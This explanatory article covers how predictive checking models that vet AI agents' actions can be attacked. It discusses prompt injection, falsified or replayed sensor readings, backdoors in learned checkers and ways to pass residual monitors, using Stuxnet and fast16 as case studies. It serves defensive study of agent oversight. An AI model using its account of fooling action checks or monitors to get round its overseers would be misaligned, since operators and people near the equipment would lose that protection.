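# Attacks on the predictive model that vets an AI agent's actions

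## How a prediction is used to approve or block an AI agent's action

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as calling a tool, editing a file, or sending a command to a pump or a switch. Most agents today run on a large language model, which writes the next action as text or as a structured command. Language models make mistakes, and text planted in a document or a web page can steer them, an attack called prompt injection. So engineers who give agents access to equipment or live computers often add a check before a proposed action is carried out. In some of these checks, a second model, called the checking model, predicts what the action would do, and the action goes ahead only if the predicted result is acceptable.

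Using a prediction to approve or block an agent's actions gives an adversary a new target. Someone who wants to send a harmful command to a pump may only need to falsify the prediction used to approve it, rather than break into the pump's controls. A false prediction can also block a command that the plant needs. Similar sabotage predates AI agents. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, concealed its activity by replaying recorded sensor readings.

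### From proposal to release

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built the whole loop in simulation, for a small mixing plant with four connected tanks and for a chemical reactor. It runs like this:

1. A monitoring program compares the sensor readings with normal operation and raises a fault, such as a clogged pipe or a failing pump.
2. Language-model agents propose a recovery. One chooses the operating state to aim for, and another chooses the commands that should get the plant there.
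3. A simulation of the plant runs those commands forward from the current conditions and returns the predicted course and end state.
4. Ordinary program code, for the most part, compares that prediction with fixed limits, including the plant's interlocks (conditions that must hold before a device may run).
5. A plan that passes goes to the plant. A plan that fails goes back to the agents with the reason, and if no acceptable plan turns up in time, a separate safety system takes over.

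The prediction and the comparison fit in one line. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, writes it down for an agent that proposes commands to a power grid. Let *x* be the estimated state of the grid now, *a* the proposed action, *f* the model that predicts the next state, and *S* the set of states that count as safe. Then:

release *a* only if *f*(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*

In Rafy's grid, a state belongs to *S* if the network stays connected, no line carries more than its rating, every generator stays within its limits, and any cut to customers' supply stays within a budget. When a command fails the test, the system does not execute it. Instead, it returns a list of the limits the command would have broken and passes the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

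The rule uses *x* and *f* as substitutes for the grid itself. Software estimates *x* from measurements, and *f* is somebody's description of how the grid behaves.

Some systems replace a dangerous command with a safer one instead of only approving or blocking it. Control engineers have long used these systems, called safety filters, and *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the design to AI agents. A monitor scores the candidate action, and a fallback policy supplies a substitute when the score is bad. In the predictive version that *Physical AI* (2026) describes, the filter looks for a backup path, a way to reach a safe state after the proposed command. If there is none, it picks the closest command that does have one. A deceived filter can therefore issue a wrong command of its own, which a plain gate cannot do.

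### The models that do the predicting

Rafy's *f* is a set of simplified, linear physical equations for how power divides among the lines of a network. On a test grid of 14 connection points, the whole check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds. Such a model needs no training, but someone has to enter the line ratings and the network layout, and those entries can be wrong.

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular machine or network, kept up to date with measurements from it. The plant simulation of Vyas and colleagues is one, and Rafy also applies the term to the grid model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes digital twins from world models, which are learned models that predict what an environment will look like after an action. A twin represents one asset, and its accuracy is limited by how closely it is synchronised with that asset,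 whereas a world model may learn regularities that hold across many machines and tasks. The two can overlap in practice.

Another group of models makes forecasts. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries, lists models that spot early signs of equipment trouble, estimate when a machine will need maintenance, or predict the frequency of a power grid. Forecasters often predict demand or wear without taking the proposed action into account, and a rule then determines whether an action such as running the machine for another week is acceptable.

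The checker in *WAtcher* (2026) uses predicted camera views to score a robot's proposed movement before it takes effect. On movements proposed by the robot's own control policy, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) of 85.3%. A version that used only the current views reached 80.2%, and one given future views from a simulator reached 89.9%. So the prediction helps, but much of the verdict comes from the current views.

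A checking model that engineers train from data, like this one, is a learned checker. Two from 2026 do the job for software agents.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) vets the actions of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its motivating case is an agent that changes the computer's main Python version to get a project running. The change looks like a harmless fix but later breaks other software that depends on the old version. SafePred uses a language model as its world model. The model receives a text description of the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its last few steps and a set of safety policies. It predicts in words what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the task in the longer run. The same model then names the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and a fixed formula turns those violations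 into a risk score. The action may run if its score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its plan. With GPT-4o, now an old model, as the agent, the share of tasks that complied with policy rose from 87.0% to 99.0% on OS-Harm, a safety test for computer-using agents, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, a test built on prompt injection.

DreamGuard (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network to keep a running summary of the agent's history, stored as a fixed-size list of numbers rather than as text. For each proposed action, the network predicts what that summary will be one step later. DreamGuard uses the predicted summary to compute two scores: the risk that this action does damage, and the risk that the whole run is drifting towards damage. It blocks the action if the first score is high, puts it on hold if the combined score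 is high, and otherwise lets it through. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using runs they had labelled safe, to cap the rate of false alarms. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of long runs in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs. A call took about 25 milliseconds on average, compared with seven seconds or more for SafePred. SafePred also did much worse in this comparison than in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

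SafePred gives a person reviewing a blocked action a written reason, while DreamGuard gives them two numbers and an internal state that nobody can read directly. Wang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of models that compress the world into such states, because the compression may lose information about hazards and an auditor may not be able to tell.

### A tank with a false reading

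Suppose a water tank with a limit of 90% is 70% full, and an agent proposes to add 30 percentage points. The model uses simple addition and correctly predicts 100%, which is over the limit, so the check blocks the fill. Now suppose an adversary changes the reading from 70% to 55% on its way to the check. The model predicts 85%, the check approves the command, and the real tank goes to 100%. This is a false approval, in which the check passes a harmful action.

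The same check can also make the opposite error. Suppose the tank is at 20% and something downstream depends on it, so the agent rightly asks to add 30 points, which would bring it to 50%. A false reading of 65% makes the prediction 95%, and the check stops the fill. This is a false block, in which the check stops an action that is safe or needed. If the tank holds cooling water, the false block may be the worse of the two errors.

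The addition and the limit were correct in both cases. For a fill of 30 points, the check approves whenever the reading is 60% or less, so the adversary only has to move the reading across that line. If the true level is 70%, lowering the reading by 10 points gets the fill approved, while at a true level of 20% the reading has to be raised by more than 40 points to get it blocked. Actions close to a limit are therefore easier to attack, because a smaller change in the reading reverses the decision.

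One remedy is to keep a margin. If the operator lowers the limit to 80%, the line moves to 50%, and the false reading of 55% no longer works. But the system then also refuses a fill when the reading of 55% is accurate, even though the tank would have ended at a safe 85%. Rafy makes the same point about grids, where cautious thresholds reduce false approvals but increase false blocks, and leaves the choice to whoever runs the network. An attacker can also still get past the margin by falsifying the reading by a larger amount.

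Handing doubtful cases to a person offers limited protection. In the false approval, no one is called because the case doesn't count as doubtful under the rule. In the false block, the operator is called but may well see the same 65% reading on the screen. This is presumably why CISA advises plants to train their staff on alternative sensors, including human senses. Someone who looks into the tank can check it without relying on the same wiring.

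### What an adversary can reach

Wang and colleagues list the places where a system with a world model is open to attack. Four of them matter most for an approval check.

- The measurements. In false data injection, an attacker replaces or alters readings on their way to the system that uses them, as with the tank. A replay attack feeds the system old, genuine readings in place of current ones. Sensor spoofing deceives the sensor itself with a false physical or radio signal, so that the reading is wrong before anyone transmits it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make its output wrong, and it mainly concerns learned checkers.
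- The model or its parameters. If somebody changes the stored limit from 90% to 100%, the correct reading of 70% leads to a false approval.
- The training data. This applies only to models that learn. An attacker who can add or alter examples may leave a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.
- The proposed action. Prompt injection can make the agent ask for something harmful, and this is the attack that predictive checks are there to stop.

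For an agent that works on a computer, the "measurement" is largely the text on the screen. SafePred's world model receives a description of the same screen the agent works from, so a sentence that an outsider places on a web page can reach both the agent and its checker. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, describes the grid version of this problem and argues that agreement between an agent and its check confirms nothing when both draw on the same evidence. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that forged audio, video or documents can also persuade a human operator to authorise an unsafe action.

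Wrong inputs can lead the check to approve unsafe actions even when nobody is attacking. Rafy tested this by changing the simulated grid while leaving the checking model as it was. When load readings were off by random amounts of up to 20%, the check approved 5.63% of the unsafe actions. When every line could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it approved 30.09%. Rafy's explanation is that random errors partly cancel across a network, while line ratings that are all too high skew every prediction in the same direction. An attacker has no reason to choose errors that cancel, so the 5.63% figure is a poor guide to what deliberately false data could do.

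### Residuals and what an attacker knows

The standard way to catch false measurements is to compare them with what the model expected. The difference is the residual:

residual = measured value − expected value

Suppose the tank was 70% full an hour ago and no valve has opened since. The model predicts 70%, but the sensor reads 55%, so the residual is −15 points. If the sensor normally varies by only about a point, a residual this large triggers an alarm. Vyas and colleagues mention residual monitoring as one way to detect faults in their plant.

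The test checks whether the readings are consistent, not whether they are true. If the attacker also controls the meter on the drain pipe and makes it report an outflow of 15 points, the model predicts 55%, the sensor shows 55%, and the residual is zero. Power engineers have known for years, as Xia recounts, that coordinated false data passes the usual residual tests if it fits the equations of the grid. Any detector also has limited time to work. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a protective relay that works in cycles of 4 milliseconds, while one method for authenticating recordings must first collect 15 to 20 seconds of signal. They conclude that detection alone should not have the authority to decide.

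Whether an attacker can keep the residual small depends on what the attacker knows. Security researchers call this knowledge white-box if it covers the full details of the model, grey-box if it is partial, and black-box if it is limited to inputs and outputs, or less. An attacker who does not know the tank's limit might report 65% and achieve nothing, because the prediction of 95% still fails the check.

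Attackers also differ in whether they adapt to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses the attack to suit it. If the defence uses a residual alarm, for instance, the attacker looks for false readings that won't set it off. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, a study that tries one fixed manipulation against one fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying. They also don't count good performance under random noise as evidence about an adaptive attacker.

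### The trusted base

Every security guarantee assumes that an attacker can't reach some parts of the system, called the trusted base. Rafy's guarantee is that no released command leads to a state outside *S*. It holds if every command passes through the check, the equipment carries out only released commands, and *f* predicts exactly the quantities that *S* refers to. The trusted base consists of the checking program, the state estimate, the network model, the list of limits, and the access controls on the equipment. The adversary can control only the text the agent reads.

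Within those bounds, the check blocked every unsafe command in 500 simulated trials under attack. Rafy had set a proposal generator to favour unsafe commands, and it produced 421, all of which would have run without the check. Rafy is cautious about this result, which confirms only that the program follows its own rule, because the equations and data used in the check had also determined beforehand which commands counted as unsafe.

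But the guarantee covers only one of the four points of entry, a corrupted proposal. It assumes that the measurements have not been tampered with and that the model is correct, and a model built from physical equations has no training data to corrupt. Vyas and colleagues make a similar assumption when they take the fault diagnosis as given. *Physical AI* says more generally that a safety filter needs fresh state estimates with justified bounds on their uncertainty, and a fallback for when its calculation fails.

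A learned checker has a larger trusted base than Rafy because it relies on training data and learned parameters instead of equations. The boundary of that base is even harder to draw when the checker is a language model, because outsiders can often write the text it reads. CISA's guidance for industrial plants is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". SafePred gives a language model nearly that role in desktop and web software, where no such guidance applies.

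## Stuxnet and the replay of recorded sensor readings

The Stuxnet malware attacked the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It was discovered in 2010, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who analyzed its code, chiefly Ralph Langner, an industrial control security specialist, and the antivirus company Symantec. The code contains two separate attacks on the plant's centrifuges, one that raised the gas pressure inside them and one that changed their speed. The pressure attack used the 21-second replay of recorded sensor readings for which Stuxnet is known.

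### The overpressure attack

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed and very low pressure. Iran's centrifuges broke often, and *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the system that kept the plant running despite these failures. Each cascade had 164 centrifuges grouped into 15 stages. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others so that engineers could replace it while the rest kept running. Each centrifuge cut off raised the pressure in its stage, so every stage also had an exhaust valve that opened when the measured pressure went over a set limit. Siemens controllers, each responsible for up to six cascades, ran this protection system.

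The attack went through four steps:

1. Stuxnet's code placed itself between the controller's legitimate program and the electrical signals going to and from the plant. At first it passed the signals on unchanged, and the program worked as usual.
2. When a particular combination of process conditions occurred, the code recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds.
3. It then fed those 21 seconds to the legitimate program in a loop. The same values went to the operators' screens and to any alarm software. The program kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect on the valves.
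4. The malware closed the valves at both ends of the cascade. Gas went on flowing in and could not get out, so the pressure rose.

The exhaust valves complicated the attack because they were controlled by small separate pressure controllers, one for each stage. Langner assumes, "with some uncertainty left", that Stuxnet falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers would treat any pressure as normal. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013), Symantec's analysis of the earliest known version, describes pressure values that the code stored and replayed, but does not mention decalibration.

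The two analyses also differ on what the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues found that the code waited for the pressure to reach about five times its normal value, at which the gas could turn solid and do serious damage. Langner notes that the code closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, and concludes that the attackers meant to wear the rotors out early without causing an obvious disaster.

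### The speed attack and the old values on the screen

In 2009 the attackers turned to a different set of controllers, which governed the speed of the rotors. The new code drove the rotors about a third too fast for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill, then brought them back up to speed.

Many accounts attribute the 21-second loop to the speed attack, including *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), a paper about detecting replays. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. By his analysis, the speed attack suspended the controller's legitimate program, which normally updates the rotor speeds in the controller's memory. Monitoring software reads the speeds from that memory, so it kept receiving the last values from before the attack. The unchanging values looked right because rotor speed is constant in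 normal operation. Langner adds that staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down if they had taken off their protective headsets.

According to the February 2011 edition of Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, however, the speed attack did have its own replay. Symantec reports that Stuxnet stored the motor drives' earlier operating frequencies and, during the sabotage, used functions it had taken over on the Windows computer to play them back to WinCC, the Siemens monitoring software. Symantec and Langner may disagree partly because they looked at different components, since Langner's argument is about the code on the controller. But both place the 21-second recording in the pressure attack, so the popular version is wrong whichever of them is right about the speed attack.

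Symantec and Langner also disagreed over whether the pressure attack was ever operational. In the samples Symantec had in 2011, a missing function kept the attack code from starting, and Symantec judged the code unfinished. Langner (2011) found it implausible that somebody had disabled the code on purpose, and said that nobody knew whether it had run at Natanz. McDonald and colleagues later examined a version that someone had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, and it contained the missing parts in working form.

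### What nobody knows about the damage

In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) tried to estimate the damage using international inspectors' reports. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. In one section of the plant, 11 of 18 cascades were out of use. This was more breakage than Albright and his colleagues expected, even for centrifuges with a failure rate of up to 10% a year.

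They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, but they couldn't rule out badly made parts as the cause or confirm that Natanz used the kinds of motor drive the speed attack searches for. An attack run may also have ended before the rotors reached the commanded speed. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose in the same months.

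All of this concerns the period of the speed attack, and there is even less evidence about the pressure attack. McDonald and colleagues call its success unclear and think the change of method may mean it had not done everything the attackers wanted. The code that loops the recording is well documented, but none of these analyses shows that the recording ever deceived an operator.

### Why a recording passes a residual test

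One might expect a model of the plant to notice, because false readings should make the residual grow. In a steady process they don't.

Suppose a vessel is normally kept at a pressure of 50 units and its sensor readings vary by up to 1 unit. The model predicts 50. An attacker replays readings from an hour ago, such as 49.6, 50.3 and 50.1, when the pressure was also 50. The residuals, or differences between the readings and the prediction, stay as small as usual whatever the real pressure is now. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, call such readings "statistically correct". The attacker needs no model of the plant to produce them, unlike an attacker who must calculate false readings that fit the equations of a power grid.

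The switch from live to recorded readings can leave a trace. If the pressure was 50.9 and the recording starts at 49.2, the residual jumps. But the software that estimates the plant's state keeps correcting itself from the readings it receives, so its estimate soon matches the recording and the jump fades. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier work showing that, under certain stability conditions, the detection rate falls to the false alarm rate. An alarm that goes off in 1% of ordinary periods then goes off in only 1% of attacked ones, so it doesn't help the operator detect an attack. Most of that work covered linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes, but the paper shows that the residual alarm can fail in nonlinear plants as well.

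Stuxnet's timing fits this explanation. McDonald and colleagues found that the code waited for the plant to settle before recording anything, a wait that could take about 30 days. The valves had to hold still for 300 snapshots in a row, with most of the pressure readings in their expected range. A recording made during start-up would show rising pressures, which would look wrong if replayed after the plant had settled.

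### Physical watermarking

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli published a defense against replayed readings in 2009, the year before Stuxnet came to light. In this method, which engineers call physical watermarking, the defender adds a small random signal to the commands sent to the plant and keeps its values secret. The plant's response to that signal shows up in live sensor readings. A recording contains at best the response to an earlier random signal, so it doesn't match the current one.

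*Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) later extended the work to falsified sensor readings in general. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues class the method as active detection, in which the defender disturbs the system to expose an attack. Passive detection, which only analyses the data it receives, can fail against a capable adversary however well it is tuned.

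*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) gives the test in a simple form. Let *z*ₜ be the reading at step *t*, *u*ₜ the ordinary command and *e*ₜ the secret addition. *A* describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and *B* how strongly a command acts on it. The residual is then

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ₊₁ − *A z*ₜ − *B*(*u*ₜ + *e*ₜ)

With live readings, *z*ₜ₊₁ includes the plant's response to the secret signal *e*ₜ, and the formula subtracts that response, leaving only noise. In a replay, the response is missing but the formula still subtracts it, so the residual tends to go down when *e*ₜ goes up. The defender looks for this correlation.

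In a simple example, a tank's water level should stay constant. At each step, the defender secretly adds or removes one percentage point of water, and noise shifts the measured change by up to 0.2 points. The attacker's recording comes from an earlier period, when the defender made a different secret sequence of additions and removals.

| Step | Secret change | Measured change, live | Residual, live | Measured change, replay | Residual, replay |
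| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| 4 | +1 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 6 | +1 | +1.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −2.1 |

The defender multiplies each residual by the secret change for that step and averages the results. The live readings give −0.02, practically zero, and the replay gives −1.03. In steps 2, 4 and 5 the recording passes because the old signal had the same sign as the new one. The signs match about half the time, so the defender needs several steps to detect a replay. Without a secret signal, the recording would differ from the expected change of zero only by noise of up to 0.2 points, just like the live readings.

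### What the signal costs and whom it misses

The watermark makes control worse even when nobody is attacking, because the tank's level moves up or down by a point at every step and the pump works harder. The defender could make the changes smaller, but changes of 0.1 points would be hard to tell from noise of up to 0.2, so the test would need many more steps. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* treats the choice as an optimisation problem, making detection as likely as possible while keeping the loss of control quality under a fixed limit. For the kind of controller it studies, the random signal doesn't change the best control rule, which makes the loss easier to calculate.

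Chen, Cecilia and colleagues survey several ways engineers have found to limit the use or effects of the added signal. Some engineers add it only at intervals or cap how often it appears. Others base the probability of the next addition on the current residual, or restrict the signal's effect on the most sensitive parts of the plant. In their own method, Chen, Cecilia and colleagues design the signal together with the controller and the state estimator, and they have tried this in numerical simulations.

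The more serious limit is that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme misses attackers who work out a model of the plant, as Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro found in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2016). If these attackers can also see the commands, they can calculate how a live plant would respond and send that instead of a recording. The scheme also depends on where the random signal enters. In the version Satchidanandan and Kumar propose in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, the actuator (the device that carries out the command) adds the signal, and the sensor has no access to its values. This catches a sensor that sends false readings but assumes that the actuator works as specified.

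That assumption would have been doubtful at Natanz, because the malware sat on the controller, between the program and the valves, where it could have read any secret signal that the program added. The 21-second loop would have failed a watermark test, since it kept repeating the response to one old stretch of signal. But attackers who expected a watermark could have used the secret signal to calculate convincing readings. A test running on the same controller might also have been unable to raise the alarm, because the program's outputs no longer had any effect. Both the signal and the test would have had to come from equipment that Stuxnet had not infected.

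### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to produce a policy that keeps the signal faint in normal operation and strengthens it when the detector's output suggests an attack. They tested it on an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated mass and spring, and a physical stepper motor. It detected replays faster than the watermarks they compared it with and disturbed the machine less. Engineers need logs of normal operation to build the simulator used for training, and they have to tune the method for each process.

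In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a learned predictive model. Their experiment comes closest to an AI agent's checker. In their simulation, a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm, and a neural network chooses its movements using camera images. The attacker replaces the live images with recorded ones. No simple equation predicts what a camera will see next, so they trained a second network to do it. This network works with a 64-number summary of each image and predicts the summaries four steps ahead from the commands, including the secret signal. The detector compares the predictions with the images that arrive and adds up the evidence over time.

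Their analysis concerns the spread of the residuals. A replay leaves the average residual roughly where it was, but both the old secret signal and the current one now add to the variation. For a single quantity, the relation is

variance under replay ≈ ordinary variance + *B*² × (variance of the old signal + variance of the current signal)

For the tank above, this comes to 0.025 + 1 + 1, or about 2.03. The squares of the six replay residuals in the table average 2.09.

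With the watermark, the detector raised an alarm in all 30 attacked runs. In 29 of them, it did so only after the replay had begun, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the other, it also raised one alarm too early. It raised false alarms in 6 of 30 clean runs as well. Without the watermark, the detector missed all 30 attacks. At least in this task, a learned model that predicts camera images gave no protection by itself against a plausible recording.

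In a separate test, a supervisor stopped the arm when the suspicion persisted. The robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 attacked runs without that stop and in none with it. Two of the 30 stops came before the attack had started. The stop relies on sensors in the robot's own joints. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker can't tamper with these sensors or observe the secret signal. The results therefore provide little evidence about an adaptive attacker of the kind Rubio-Hernán and colleagues considered.

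### What carries over to an AI agent

Stuxnet shows how a replay can hide damage while it happens, but it involved no AI. Nothing at Natanz predicted the outcome of a proposed action, and the malware needed no approval because it operated the valves itself. The attack is therefore not evidence that anyone has used a replay to get a command through a predictive check.

The protection program that Stuxnet targeted did a job similar to a checking model's. It read the state of the plant and used a rule to decide what the valves should do, and the attack left that rule intact. If an AI agent and its checker read the same channel, a replay reaches both. For example, the false reading of 55% that causes a tank to be overfilled could be a recording from when the tank really was at 55%.

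An attacker may need less access than Stuxnet had. At Natanz, the malware had to control both the readings and the valves. If an AI agent issues the harmful command itself, by mistake or because of an injected prompt, an attacker who controls only the readings can get the predictive model to approve it.

Watermarking carries over best to plants where an ordinary controller works underneath the agent and adjusts something continuous, such as the speed of a pump. That controller can add the secret signal, and the checker can then test whether its readings are live before it approves anything. Many of an agent's own commands, such as opening a circuit breaker or deleting a file, can't carry the signal because they can't be varied by small random amounts. A large command can still expose a replay, because the recording won't show the command's effect. If the agent adds enough water to raise a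 tank's level by 30 percentage points and the reading stays at 55%, something is clearly wrong, but the checker can detect this only after the tank has filled.

For readings sent as digital messages, Chen, Cecilia and colleagues mention another family of defences, in which the sender encodes each reading with a random number and the receiver decodes it with the same one. A replayed reading doesn't decode correctly because it was encoded with an earlier number. The sender and receiver must share information in advance or have an extra channel between them. The method doesn't protect against an attacker who alters the reading before the sender encodes it or after the receiver decodes it.

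An alarm doesn't restore the missing information, either. It shows that the readings aren't live, but the checker still can't judge any action without the tank's actual level. The robot arm could stop, but a plant that needs its cooling water can't always do that. An attacker might deliberately replay old readings to such a plant badly enough to set off the alarm, so that the alarm causes the false block.

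## fast16 and the falsified engineering simulation

If someone alters the program that calculates a prediction, the prediction can be wrong even when every measurement behind it is right. *fast16* (2026), an April report by the security company SentinelOne, describes malware built for this purpose. It dates the malware's main components to the summer of 2005, based on time stamps in the files. fast16 changed the results of high-precision engineering calculations, whereas most malware steals data or gives an outsider control of a machine.

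### How it altered a calculation

fast16 ran on Windows 2000 and XP. One part of it spread the malware across a network. Another part was a driver, a program that works inside the operating system, and it sat between the disk and the software that reads from it. When a user started a simulation program, the driver looked for particular stretches of code and changed them on their way into memory. Some of the new code was arithmetic that rescaled numbers the simulation was using. The user could enter correct data, run what looked like the usual program and get a plausible but wrong answer.

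SentinelOne could not tell what those numbers represented. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) reported that the tampering starts only in full-scale simulations of explosions, so someone who tested the infected program by simulating a car crash would have found nothing wrong. The tampering alters the predicted pressure in uranium as explosives compress it, a calculation central to the design of nuclear weapons.

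### Which programs it targeted

To find the targets, SentinelOne turned the malware's 101 matching rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The closest matches came from three programs. Symantec later confirmed one of them as a target and added a fourth.

| Program | Typical use | SentinelOne, April 2026 | Symantec, May 2026 |
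| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LS-DYNA | Crashes, explosions, strength of materials | Close match (version 970) | Confirmed |
| PKPM | Structural analysis | Close match | Not mentioned |
| MOHID | Movement of water | Close match | Not mentioned |
| AUTODYN | Much the same as LS-DYNA | Not mentioned | Confirmed |

A match between short stretches of code is fairly weak evidence, because unrelated programs can contain similar instructions. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis published soon after the first report, found several of the patterns in a copy of LS-DYNA from about 2005. It called LS-DYNA a likely target but said it had no "solid evidence" for this.

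Symantec had better evidence because it worked out what the inserted code does when it runs. The code checks for settings and text that fit LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. LS-DYNA is now the most firmly identified target because three analyses point to it, while only Symantec's points to AUTODYN. PKPM and MOHID now look more like by-products of the search than real targets, but they can't be ruled out because Symantec allows that some of the patterns could belong to other simulation programs.

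### Why a second computer gave the same answer

An engineer who distrusts a result may well rerun the calculation on another machine. SentinelOne points out that doing so on an uninfected machine would have exposed the sabotage, and thinks the malware spread to prevent this. It copied itself across the network through shared folders with weak or default administrator passwords, and each infected computer altered the same calculation. The second machine would produce "the right wrong answer", as SentinelOne researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade says in NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*

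Both results had the same cause, so the two computers' agreement was worthless as evidence that neither was faulty, though such agreement is normally good evidence. Xia's warning about an AI agent and a checker that share evidence applies equally to two checkers that share software or an administrator.

Changing the software might not have helped either, since the attackers targeted both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Symantec found rules for up to ten builds of the simulation programs, and the attackers seem to have added the rules for one older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers saw strange results and went back to the older version, and that the attackers then added rules for it. This is a guess, and it assumes that the rules appear in the file in the order the attackers wrote them.

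The malware normally didn't install itself on a computer that had any of 18 security products, presumably to avoid discovery, so a machine with one of those products might have kept giving correct results even on an infected network.

### Who made it, and against whom

The name fast16 became public in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One leaked file was meant to help NSA operators avoid clashes with other countries' hackers. It lists drivers that the operators might find on a computer they had broken into. Some entries include an instruction to pull back, but the entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on".

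So the NSA knew about the malware and apparently didn't regard it as hostile. That doesn't show that the NSA wrote it, because an ally's tool might have had the same entry. SentinelOne names no country, but it argues that the makers were experienced engineers from a government or military background, because the files contain version labels in a style common on much older Unix systems. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* presented the findings as evidence that the United States may have developed the malware. When NPR asked, the NSA and the CIA said they had nothing to offer, and the Israeli military did not reply.

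The case for Iran as the target is circumstantial but fairly strong. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a Washington think tank, Iran's weapons programme of the early 2000s used computer modelling extensively. The institute's president, David Albright, says that people in Iran were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time. In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, Albright says that the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed all point to Iran, but that North Korea and possibly Syria can't be excluded. The article describes nuclear experts as "certain" that the target was Iran, a stronger claim than Albright makes in it.

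The dates are also a little awkward, because a 2007 US intelligence assessment held that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the surviving copy of fast16 was compiled. Israeli and German agencies believed that the work resumed in 2005. Albright also thinks it resumed, but on a much smaller scale and with computer simulations rather than physical tests.

SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet. Zero Day calls the two contemporary because it dates Stuxnet from its development rather than its discovery.

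### What it did to the engineers' work

None of the published analyses includes results from a simulation that fast16 altered in real use. Guerrero-Saade is sure that somebody deployed it, because otherwise there would have been nothing to find, and the NSA's list supports this. But no outsider knows when the attackers used it, whether the victims found it, or whether it delayed any weapon.

The sources disagree on the direction of the error. In Zero Day's account, the false pressure made sound designs look like failures, so that engineers would waste time on a problem that didn't exist. Reversemode, writing before Symantec had identified the simulations, guessed that engineers would think a material was stronger than it was, and the real part would fail early. For a check on an AI agent's actions, Zero Day's version would correspond to a false block and Reversemode's to a false approval.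 Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just odd numbers. In its own trial, the tampered simulation showed more compression than it should have, which is hard to reconcile with Zero Day's account of designs that appeared to fail.

It is also unclear how well the deception would have worked on an expert. Albright told Zero Day that a reduction of 1 to 5% would probably not have looked unusual on a graph. But Symantec notes that the malware changed single outputs and left related ones alone, so the numbers might no longer have been consistent with each other. If engineers did go back to an older version, they had noticed something. Albright doubts that anyone used the false numbers in a real device, and expects that the engineers were just frustrated by results they couldn't fix.

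### Correct readings and a false prediction

fast16 involved no AI agent, and no program used the simulation's result to approve or block a command. People read the results and decided what to do. But the method would work against a checking model too, and it differs from the attacks on measurements in ways that matter for defence.

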